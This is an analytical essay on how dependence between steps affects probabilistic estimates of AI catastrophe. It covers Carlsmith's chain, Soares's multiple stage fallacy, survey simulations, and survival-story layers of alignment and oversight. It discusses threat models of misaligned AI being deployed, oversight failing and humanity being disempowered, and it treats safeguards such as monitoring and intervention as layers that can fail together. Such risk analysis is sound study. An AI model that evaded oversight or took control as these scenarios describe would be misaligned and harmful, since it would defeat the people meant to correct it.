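The probability $h$ that alignment is hard is still between 0.3 and 0.6, and the steps are independent once the difficulty is known. Both steps are likelier when alignment is hard, so the lower bound uses $h = 0.3$ and the upper bound uses $h = 0.6$:

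$$0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.128,$$
$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.441.$$

With five ranges, the strong extension has $2^5 = 32$ extreme points, and checking all of them gives the same interval. The epistemic extension also gives this interval. The two extensions differ on the probability that exactly one step happens, which ranges from 0.145 to 0.378 under the strong extension and from 0.142 to 0.402 under the epistemic one.

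Without the driver, the assessor's range would be $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.245$ to 0.60 for $A$ and 0.215 to 0.54 for $B$. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.053 to 0.324, which is too low at both ends.

The assessor may doubt that the steps are independent even when the difficulty is known. Perhaps a careless developer would make both more likely in either state. Using the Fréchet bounds within each state removes the assumption. If alignment is hard, both steps happen with probability at least $0.7 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.3$ and at most 0.8. If it is easy, the bounds are 0 and 0.15. Averaging over the states gives

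$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.09 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.54.$$

| Method | Probability that both steps happen |
|---|---|
| Multiply the unconditional intervals | 0.053 to 0.324 |
| Fréchet bounds on the unconditional intervals | 0 to 0.540 |
| Fréchet bounds within each state | 0.090 to 0.540 |
| Multiply the interval for $A$ by the interval for $B$ given $A$ | 0.102 to 0.466 |
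| Joint set, steps independent in each state | 0.128 to 0.441 |

In this example, the driver does nothing for the Fréchet upper bound, but it raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.09.

In the fourth row, the assessor uses conditional steps without mentioning difficulty. After learning that $A$ happened, they would raise the range for hard alignment from 0.3–0.6 to 0.67–0.96, and the range for $B$ would become 0.417 to 0.777. The product is valid but slightly too wide, because its ends combine values that can't hold at the same time. $A$ is least likely overall when its probability under easy alignment is 0.05. But $B$ given $A$ is least likely when that same probability is 0.15, since $A$ is then weaker evidence that alignment is hard.

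Now suppose the assessor thinks that if alignment is hard, developers will deploy more readily when monitoring is good. They therefore pair 0.9 for $A$ with 0.6 for $B$, and 0.7 for $A$ with 0.8 for $B$, and rule out the other combinations. Under hard alignment, the probability of both steps is then 0.54 or 0.56, and the interval for the whole chain narrows to $[0.164, 0.345]$.

A standard credal network can't record this link directly because it combines the local ranges freely. Listing complete sets of values doesn't help either, because each list covers only one step and this link is between two. The assessor can instead add another root, "quality of monitoring", with a probability range of 0 to 1 and exact step probabilities in each of its states. This root selects a combination of step probabilities without putting a minimum weight on either combination. *On the Complexity of Strong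 and Epistemic Credal Networks* uses the same device to rewrite any credal network under strong independence so that only the roots are imprecise and the roots are completely unconstrained.

### Computing the bounds in larger networks

For the two-step example, a linear program would have eight unknowns, one for each combination of hard or easy, $A$ or not, and $B$ or not. A condition such as "$B$ has probability at least 0.6 given hard alignment and $A$" becomes linear after multiplying out:

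$$p(\text{hard}, A, B) \ge 0.6\; p(\text{hard}, A).$$

This works for the epistemic extension of any network, but the number of unknowns grows as quickly as it did under unknown interaction, so De Bock recommends using it directly only for small networks. Strong independence adds products of unknowns, which aren't linear. Most algorithms for strong independence search through combinations of extreme points or use nonlinear optimization.

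The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

| Shape of the network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states in a chain, predicting the latest from earlier readings | Fast | Fast |
| Tree, where each variable has at most one parent | NP-hard | Fast |
| At most one path between any two variables, ignoring arrow directions | NP-hard | NP-hard |
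| Any graph | Harder still | Harder still |

The middle two entries under strong independence apply when variables can have three or more values. If every variable has only two, the 2U algorithm is exact and fast for both shapes. For trees under irrelevance, de Cooman and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of variables. De Bock extends the approach to some graphs that aren't trees by breaking a large problem into smaller ones. In the bottom row, finding the bounds means searching an enormous number of ordinary networks, each of which may be slow to evaluate.

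These results matter little for a single risk chain. A chain with a two-state driver and six steps has thirteen ranges (one for the driver and two per step) and at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations of endpoints. The formula above needs only two sums, so a spreadsheet is enough.

Cozman and Mauá's 2020 tutorial lists three packages for larger problems. CREMA computes exact bounds by working through extreme points, or approximate bounds by linear programming. OpenCossan, a Matlab package for risk analysis, computes approximate bounds, and iHMM handles chains of hidden states. The tutorial estimates that exact nonlinear optimization works for at most "a few dozens of variables", with few solvers available and frequent numerical problems.

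The best approximate method in the tutorial optimizes one variable's local distributions while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next variable, until nothing improves. Every value it finds comes from an admissible distribution, so its interval is never too wide, but it can be too narrow and so understate the risk of a catastrophe. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* proposes an approximation whose interval is meant to contain the true one. In tests on chains, where exact answers are available for comparison, the intervals were often too wide to be useful. The approximation also has to be set up carefully, or its interval can exclude part of the true one. In the example with four states, one version that matches all the ranges gives a lower bound of 0.54, above the true 0.52.

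### Tipping points in the climate system

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) tried something close to this construction in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. They asked experts about five events: a reorganization of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to a more persistent El Niño. The shared driver was global warming. The experts gave separate probability ranges for low warming (under 2 °C above the level of 2000), medium warming (2 to 4 °C) and high warming (above 4 °C), over the period up to 2200.

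Fifty-two scientists filled in a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43. They chose which events to comment on and rated their own expertise. For each event, they first said whether triggering it was more or less likely than not, then ruled out the verbal labels for probability that clearly didn't fit their belief, and finally gave a lower and an upper probability. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the scientists could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

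The ranges were wide, with a third covering at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Yet with one exception, every expert's lower and upper probabilities rose or stayed level as warming increased. For high warming, most experts' lower probabilities for Greenland and the Amazon were above 0.5.

Kriegler and colleagues asked experts whether learning that one event had been triggered would change their probability for another, rather than assuming that the events were independent once the warming was known. For twelve of the twenty ordered pairs of events, a majority of respondents saw some effect. In seven of those twelve, most thought the first event would make the second more likely. Experts then gave a range for the factor by which the probability would change. Kriegler and colleagues combined the ranges of those who agreed with the majority about the direction, and always kept the possibility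 of no effect.

Limiting how much one event can raise the probability of another gives a higher lower bound on the probability that at least one happens. As a simplified example that ignores the order of the events, suppose two events each have a probability of 0.3. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability of at least one can be as low as 0.3, since they might always happen together. If learning of one would at most double the probability of the other, the probability of both is at most $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, so the probability of at least one is at least $0.3 + 0.3 - 0.18 = 0.42$. If the events were independent, it would be 0.51.

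To combine the experts for each event, the study averaged the lower probabilities of those with the most relevant expertise, and averaged their upper probabilities too. It did this once with equal weights. It then let each expert's weight vary from zero to double the equal share, and took the lowest and highest averages. The resulting lower probabilities that at least one of the five events would be triggered were:

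| Warming | Equal weights | Variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper probabilities were useless because they were about 1 in every case except low warming with equal weights (0.86). The upper probabilities of five events with wide ranges soon add up to more than 1.

The experts mostly differed from event to event, so the study also sampled combinations, taking one expert's range for Greenland, another's for the Amazon, and so on. At least 96% of the resulting intervals lay inside the interval from variable weights. This supports the claim that 0.16 and 0.56 are very cautious, provided that different experts' estimates can sensibly be combined.

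Kriegler and colleagues put no probabilities on the three levels of warming, so they did not produce a full joint credal set. A reader who adds probabilities of at least 0.5 for medium warming and at least 0.2 for high warming gets a lower probability of $0.5 \times 0.16 + 0.2 \times 0.56$, or about 0.19, that at least one event occurs.

The study has weaknesses that an AI version would share. Volunteers may worry more about tipping points than other scientists do, and asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues thought that using ranges would reduce the second problem, because an expert could register a concern and still give a lower probability of zero. Experts gave a lower probability of zero in 71% of cases for low warming and 10% for high. The three warming levels are also broad, so some of the width may reflect different temperature paths within a level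 rather than doubt about the event. Experts also gave only one range of factors for each pair of events, whatever the warming, to keep the questions manageable.

Another way to handle the same problem is to simulate. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* ran a model of four interacting tipping elements with 11,000 combinations of parameters for every temperature path. The risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one element tips. This gives a single estimate, whereas Kriegler and colleagues had only a lower bound. However, the estimate depends on how the parameter values were sampled as well as on their ranges.

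### Moving the guesswork to the driver

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for it is no better founded than a range for one of the steps. But an assessor who gives $A$ an unconditional range has already guessed at the difficulty, by averaging over easy and hard alignment in their head. They do it again for $B$, perhaps with a different opinion about difficulty. To build the joint set, they have to state that opinion once and use it for both steps.

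Stating the driver explicitly also shows where the width of the answer comes from. In the interval example, the chain's range is 0.128–0.441. Fixing the probability of hard alignment at 0.45 and keeping the other ranges would narrow it to 0.190–0.336. Fixing every step at the midpoint of its range and leaving the probability of hard alignment open would narrow it to 0.175–0.340. Research that settled either the driver or the steps would therefore roughly halve the width. Readers who disagree about the driver can also substitute their own number without reconsidering the steps. For example, a probability of 0.8 for hard alignment gives a range of 0.34–0.58.

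Including the driver requires more judgements, with five ranges for two steps and thirteen for six. The judgements are also odder, because each range supposes a state that nobody can observe directly. "Deployment of misaligned systems, given that alignment is hard" may be no easier to think about than "failure to correct them, given that they have been deployed". In the example, conditional steps needed two ranges and gave an interval of 0.102 to 0.466, about a sixth wider than the joint set's. An assessor who trusts their conditional ranges therefore loses little by leaving the driver out, at least when it pushes both steps the same way. For them, the driver is mainly useful as a check. If they had given 0.3 to 0.6 for $B$ after supposing $A$, the model's 0.417 to 0.777 would suggest that they hadn't adjusted far enough. The extra questions are easier to justify when the driver pushes the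 steps in opposite directions, because conditional intervals can then be much too wide, as in the earlier case of visible difficulty.

A driver isn't worth including if it changes the range of only one step and the assessor knows of no link between the others, because the joint set then gives exactly the product of the unconditional intervals. It also isn't worth including if the assessor's ranges within each state are about as wide as their ranges without the driver, because the assessor then doesn't know how it affects the steps.

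A driver with a small effect on each step can still matter if the chain is long. With exact probabilities and a driver that has two states, the error from multiplying two steps' unconditional probabilities is at most a quarter of the product of the shifts the driver causes in them. If the driver shifts each probability by 0.1, the error is at most 0.0025, which is negligible unless the steps themselves are unlikely. Now suppose each step has a probability of 0.3 in one state and 0.6 in the other, and the two states are equally likely. The true joint probability is 1.11 times the product of the unconditional probabilities for two steps, and 2.85 times the product for six. An assessor can make this comparison with rough numbers before asking experts for careful ranges.

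To check whether one driver is enough, the assessor can suppose that alignment is hard and ask whether learning that $A$ has happened would still change their range for $B$. If it would, the states are too coarse. The assessor can then split "hard" into finer states, give $B$ a range that supposes $A$, or fall back on the Fréchet bounds within each state. Adding a second driver, such as timelines, takes the most work. Two drivers with two states each have four combinations, so a six-step chain needs 24 step ranges and three more for the drivers.

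## How published AI risk chains treat dependence

Carlsmith's chain makes each later premise conditional on the earlier ones, so its accuracy depends on how well he imagined the earlier premises being true when he estimated each later one. He warned that people may not fully imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and so the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". On his figures, the earlier premises mostly make the later ones more likely, so this mistake would make his 5% estimate too low.

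Carlsmith got his range of about 1% to about 40% by trying low and high estimates for the premises. Because the premises are conditional, such a range is at worst too wide. He also sampled the premise probabilities from distributions, which narrowed the range, but he noted that this missed some correlations.

Separate draws would narrow the range whether or not the extremes are actually unlikely. Suppose each of six premises has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chance. All six are at 0.9 in only one run out of 64 if a simulation draws them separately, but in half the runs if they move together. Carlsmith also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what seemed salient. A mood that raises several premises at once makes them dependent, and separate draws omit that dependence.

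He also checked whether the number of premises mattered, using the shorter argument from his appendix. It has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). Multiplying these gives 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from six premises.

Strictly, though, the three-premise argument should give at least the 5.1% that the six-premise argument does, but it gives less. The three premises hold whenever all six do, and also in some cases the six exclude, such as a catastrophe without strong incentives. Reaching 5.1% would require at least 23% for the shorter argument's last premise instead of 20%, which is a small discrepancy for such round numbers. A bigger limitation is that Carlsmith tried to make the two versions consistent, and by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. If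 he underestimated the correlations in one version, he probably did so in the other.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to be catastrophic, has called this form of argument the "multiple stage fallacy". The AI safety researcher Nate Soares applied the charge to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so an argument with $n$ steps comes out near 1 in $2^n$, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that the form of the argument had largely produced it. Soares's own probabilities for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

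The chain rule is an identity, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy in itself. If the answer is too low, either someone estimated a step's probability without properly assuming the earlier steps, or the chain includes a step that the catastrophe doesn't need. A long chain doesn't have to give a low answer. The 2026 forum post mentioned at the start multiplies the probabilities of eleven claims and gets 42%, because those probabilities average about 92%.

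Soares essentially attributes the fault to a shared driver. He argues that if the world has already passed through two surprising stages, some underlying force probably connects all the stages, so the probabilities of the later ones should rise sharply. He thinks the statistician Nate Silver missed this in a staged argument about Donald Trump's chances of winning a presidential nomination. Carlsmith replied that a good argument includes such a force as a separate premise. If the force was Trump's skill as a campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he had that skill and also allow for his winning without it.

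Soares then tested himself on the six-premise version, and his answer fell from 77% to 69%. Some fall is legitimate because the longer argument covers fewer cases, but he suspected that he hadn't adjusted enough. His estimates support that suspicion. He gave strong incentives a probability of 100%, so supposing them should not have changed his other estimates, yet his figure for the difficulty of building safe systems fell from 95% in the short version to 90% in the long one. His premise estimates were quick guesses, rounded to the nearest 5%, but they show how easily the number of steps can affect the answer.

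Giving intervals instead of single numbers doesn't prevent this. If an assessor gives every conditional step a cautious range of 0.3 to 0.7, three steps produce a range of 0.027 to 0.343. If the assessor then splits each step in two and keeps the same range for each, the six steps produce 0.0007 to 0.118. The upper bound has fallen by about two-thirds, although the assessor has learned nothing new.

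Soares's remedy is to write a chain for survival as well as one for catastrophe. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not his own estimates, give 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. If the conditions are sufficient for survival but not all necessary, 22.5% is a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. Together, the two chains would put the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 77.5%, a range that at least shows the disagreement.

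Carlsmith and Soares also discussed what the underlying force might be. To Carlsmith, the difficulty of alignment, the timing of AI and the quality of society's response seemed "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense". He thought the link more plausibly lay in what people know, such as whether Yudkowsky is right about things in general. As with the two valves that share an unknown failure rate, the steps need no physical connection, because a discovery that supports one part of Yudkowsky's outlook would also raise confidence in the others. Such a link matters just as much to an assessor's probabilities as a physical one. Carlsmith's claim of little correlation seems too strong for timing, which can affect several steps at once.

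Carlsmith was more open to changing his estimate for premise 5. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that he had been considering a higher number, to reflect a stronger correlation between the two outcomes. Doubling his estimate from 40% to 80%, with the others unchanged, would raise his total from 5.1% to 10.3%.

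### Drawing each step from a different person

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. One entrant surveyed 42 readers of AI risk forums, using a modified version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed the systems would be invented. The entrant then simulated 5,000 chains, choosing one respondent's answer at random for each step. A chain could therefore combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether humanity could regain control. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why people have seen no signs of alien civilisations.

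The estimated risk was below 3% in about half of the chains and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each chain's probability to odds, averaging the logarithms, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same chains was about 9.6%.

The geometric mean and the ordinary average respond differently to links between steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the geometric mean of many products depends only on the answers to each question, not on which answers came from the same person. This is approximately true for odds when the probabilities are small, so much of the effect of assuming independence is not visible in the 1.6%. It is visible in the ordinary average. Suppose one forecaster gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%.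 Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their steps at random gives an average of only 2.6%.

One commenter raised this problem, suspecting a "general factor of optimism" behind people's answers. The essay had already conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Its author replied with a table of correlations between the survey answers, which showed more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving the step about the difficulty of alignment. The author also pointed to a version with some steps merged, leaving four, in which low-risk chains were still common. Merging accounts for dependence among the merged steps, but not for an attitude that affects answers to every step.

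Another commenter proposed a more direct test, multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the products with the simulated chains. The last row of the table makes the same comparison for Carlsmith's reviewers, using the averages given earlier.

| Data | Average | Steps drawn separately | Each person's chain kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 survey respondents | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
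| 42 survey respondents | Ordinary | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Carlsmith's nine reviewers | Ordinary | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Some respondents skipped questions, which may account for part of the difference in the first two rows. The author thought that separate draws might be reducing the result by about 50%, but didn't consider this fatal when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the distribution is wide, but a weaker one of the headline number, which the author offered as the best estimate of the risk.

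The geometric mean is also the wrong average for someone who wants the probability of catastrophe. Suppose you toss a fair coin, then a second coin whose probability of heads is either 2% or 98%, with equal chance. The probability of two heads is 1% in the first case and 49% in the second, so it is 25% overall. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks each survey respondent is equally likely to be right should use 17.3%.

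A 2023 model built in the modelling software Analytica fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each of Carlsmith's six premises, draws the six probabilities independently, and multiplies them. Its builders acknowledge that the estimates are probably correlated, but the model doesn't represent the correlation.

They correct the essay's interpretation. As they widen the distributions around Carlsmith's answers, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. They conclude that the risk only appears to fall, since the probability of catastrophe is the mean. They also note that in a model where survival needs six successes, the same widening would raise the median risk.

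But the mean stays the same only because the draws are independent. If the steps tend to be high together, widening their distributions raises the mean, as with the two valves. Uncertainty about such steps can therefore raise the probability of catastrophe. For example, two step probabilities that each average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a mean product of 0.25 if they are independent and 0.29 if they always move together.

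Drawing each premise's probability separately also changes how many chains give a low answer, because one very low probability is enough to make the whole product low. David Thorstad gave tiny probabilities for premises 3 and 5. If his two answers are kept in the same chain, they make one chain in nine low. If a simulation draws the two premises separately from the nine reviewers, 17 chains out of 81 contain at least one of his two answers, nearly twice the share. The Analytica model put half of its distribution below 1%, although only three of the nine reviewers' own products are that low. Nine people are a small sample, but the model's builders interpret this distribution as a description of expert opinion, and it doesn't match the experts' complete chains very well.

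Participants at a workshop on the model found a further problem with premise 3. In the terms of the previous section, the driver's states were too coarse. "Alignment is hard" still leaves open worlds where careful developers have safe systems they can use for defence, worlds where one dangerous system takes over suddenly, and worlds where every system slowly fails. Anyone assessing premises 4 and 5 has to average over them all. Several participants wanted to split premise 3 into the likelihood that someone builds misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones.

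### Four layers of protection

The survival-stories model multiplies four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Grossi quotes its creators as saying that the stories face "structurally independent" challenges. The formula holds without this claim, since the chain rule covers any dependence between the layers. But the claim affects the probabilities people enter, because someone who accepts it has little reason to think oversight is less likely to work if alignment has failed.

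Grossi lowers that chance from 50% to 25%, which is how he gets from 6.25% to about 9.4%. His argument has three assumptions:

- If alignment succeeds, AI-based oversight is certain to work.
- If alignment fails, AI-based oversight can't work.
- If some form of oversight works, it is equally likely to be AI-based or of another kind.

Grossi's numbers don't fit the claim that alignment guarantees AI-based oversight. If it did, AI-based oversight would have to be at least as probable as alignment, which he puts at 50%. But he gives AI-based oversight 25%, half of the 50% he gives oversight as a whole.

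We can repair the inconsistency in two ways, with very different results. If we keep the even split, AI-based oversight and the other kind each have a probability of 50%. The two don't overlap in his calculation, so one of them always works and the probability of doom is zero. If we instead keep 50% for oversight as a whole, the AI-based kind accounts for all of it. Nothing is left to stop a disaster once alignment has failed, and the probability of doom is 12.5%.

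The number an assessor actually needs is the probability that oversight works without aligned AI, given that alignment has failed. Call it $q$. With 50% for each of the other three layers,

$$P(\text{doom}) = 0.125\,(1-q).$$

Grossi's result corresponds to $q = 0.25$ and the original result to $q = 0.5$. An assessor who gives $q$ a range of 0.2 to 0.5 gets a risk between 6.25% and 10%. Grossi's assumptions don't establish a value for $q$, though he may well be right that people overestimate it.

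His next refinement has a similar weakness. He adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning research and has also failed by this stage. Dividing the original 50% equally among three kinds leaves about 17% for the one that could still work, so the risk rises to 10.4%. Each further method that someone lists and rules out would raise it again, towards 12.5%. Grossi notices the reverse effect with survival stories that nobody has thought of. Putting them all into one extra layer with a 50% chance of failing lowers the risk to about 3.1%, and splitting that layer into four, each with a 50% chance of failing, lowers it to 0.39%. As with the multiple stage fallacy, the answer depends mainly on how many items are listed.

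In their replies to other critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that in principle their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because it may omit some ways to survive. They don't expect the overestimate to be large. But the result is an upper bound only if the conditional probabilities are right. If people overestimate the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, the risk estimate will be too low. This error could be larger than the one from omitting ways to survive.

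Cappelen and colleagues also expand oversight to include scalable oversight, in which people use each aligned AI to test a more capable one. This is a sensible addition, but it makes oversight, the last layer, depend more heavily on alignment. An assessor who includes it has to think harder about how much oversight would remain if alignment failed.

The same replies make a less obvious independence assumption when they compare a world with one superintelligent AI to a world with many. Suppose each such AI has an even chance of being aligned. In the replies' simple model, half of the AIs in the world with many are then aligned and half are misaligned, and humanity can get about half of the resources through bargaining. The replies mention several ways this could go wrong, including conflict and aligned systems being less capable. But the even split also requires the systems to turn out aligned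 or misaligned roughly independently. If the main uncertainty is how hard alignment is, nearly all of them could be aligned or nearly all misaligned, and having many systems would then protect humanity much less.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions whether one successful layer is enough. She draws on a distinction between risks that come from one sudden event and risks that accumulate. Her example of the second type is a financial crisis, in which connected banks gradually lose their resilience until a shock brings many of them down. Widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in a similar way, even if scientific barriers keep any single AI from becoming extremely capable. If so, doom doesn't require all four layers to fail, and multiplying the conditional probabilities underestimates the risk of doom even when each one is correct.

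Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI caused extinction over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough for the first layer to have failed by their definition. That preserves the formula, but an assessor estimating the probability that the first layer holds must now count slow collapse as a failure, as well as sudden breakthroughs. This is easy to forget when the layer is called a "technical plateau".

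### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer to including a shared driver. It represents cyberattacks such as ransomware with Bayesian networks, the single-probability version of credal networks. The stages of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics, and an attack succeeds only if every stage does. The networks also include AI systems' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. Conditioning on these scores captures some of the dependence between stages, because a more capable AI can help an attacker with several of them.

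Other drivers of dependence may remain after the score is fixed. For example, a poorly defended target is probably easier to attack at every stage, so multiplying the stage probabilities would understate the chance of a successful attack. Within a stage, the network can instead overstate the chance of success. When an attacker needs only one of several techniques to work, the network combines two techniques with probabilities $p$ and $q$ as if they were independent, giving $p + q - pq$. Two techniques with a 50% chance each then give the stage a 75% chance of success. But both may depend on the same weakness in the target and so work or fail together, in which case the chance is only 50%. An analyst would need to know the size of each effect to say whether the final risk estimate is too high or too low.

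*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas among methods for estimating risk. A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution, so choosing one specifies the dependence completely. Unknown interaction, by contrast, allows every copula. Data on joint failures could justify choosing a particular copula, but there are hardly any such data for AI catastrophes.

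Dependence is also a problem for safety plans that combine several imperfect techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or share failure modes. It argues for using several techniques because no known technique is safe enough alone. The Fréchet upper bound supports part of this argument. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together at most 10% of the time, so adding techniques doesn't make joint failure more likely as long as each remains as reliable as before. But the added techniques could provide anything from no benefit to complete protection, depending on how their failures are related. If the failures were independent, all three techniques would fail together 0.1% of the time.

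*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, without using numbers, that extra layers of protection help only if they address relevant failures and avoid unnecessary shared vulnerabilities. Its proposed safeguards start with evaluating an AI system and limiting its access, then add authorisation, monitoring and intervention. It notes that several of these layers may depend on the same institutions and resources. If one agency both evaluates systems and decides when to intervene, an estimate of the chance that intervention fails should assume that the agency has already missed the danger during evaluation.
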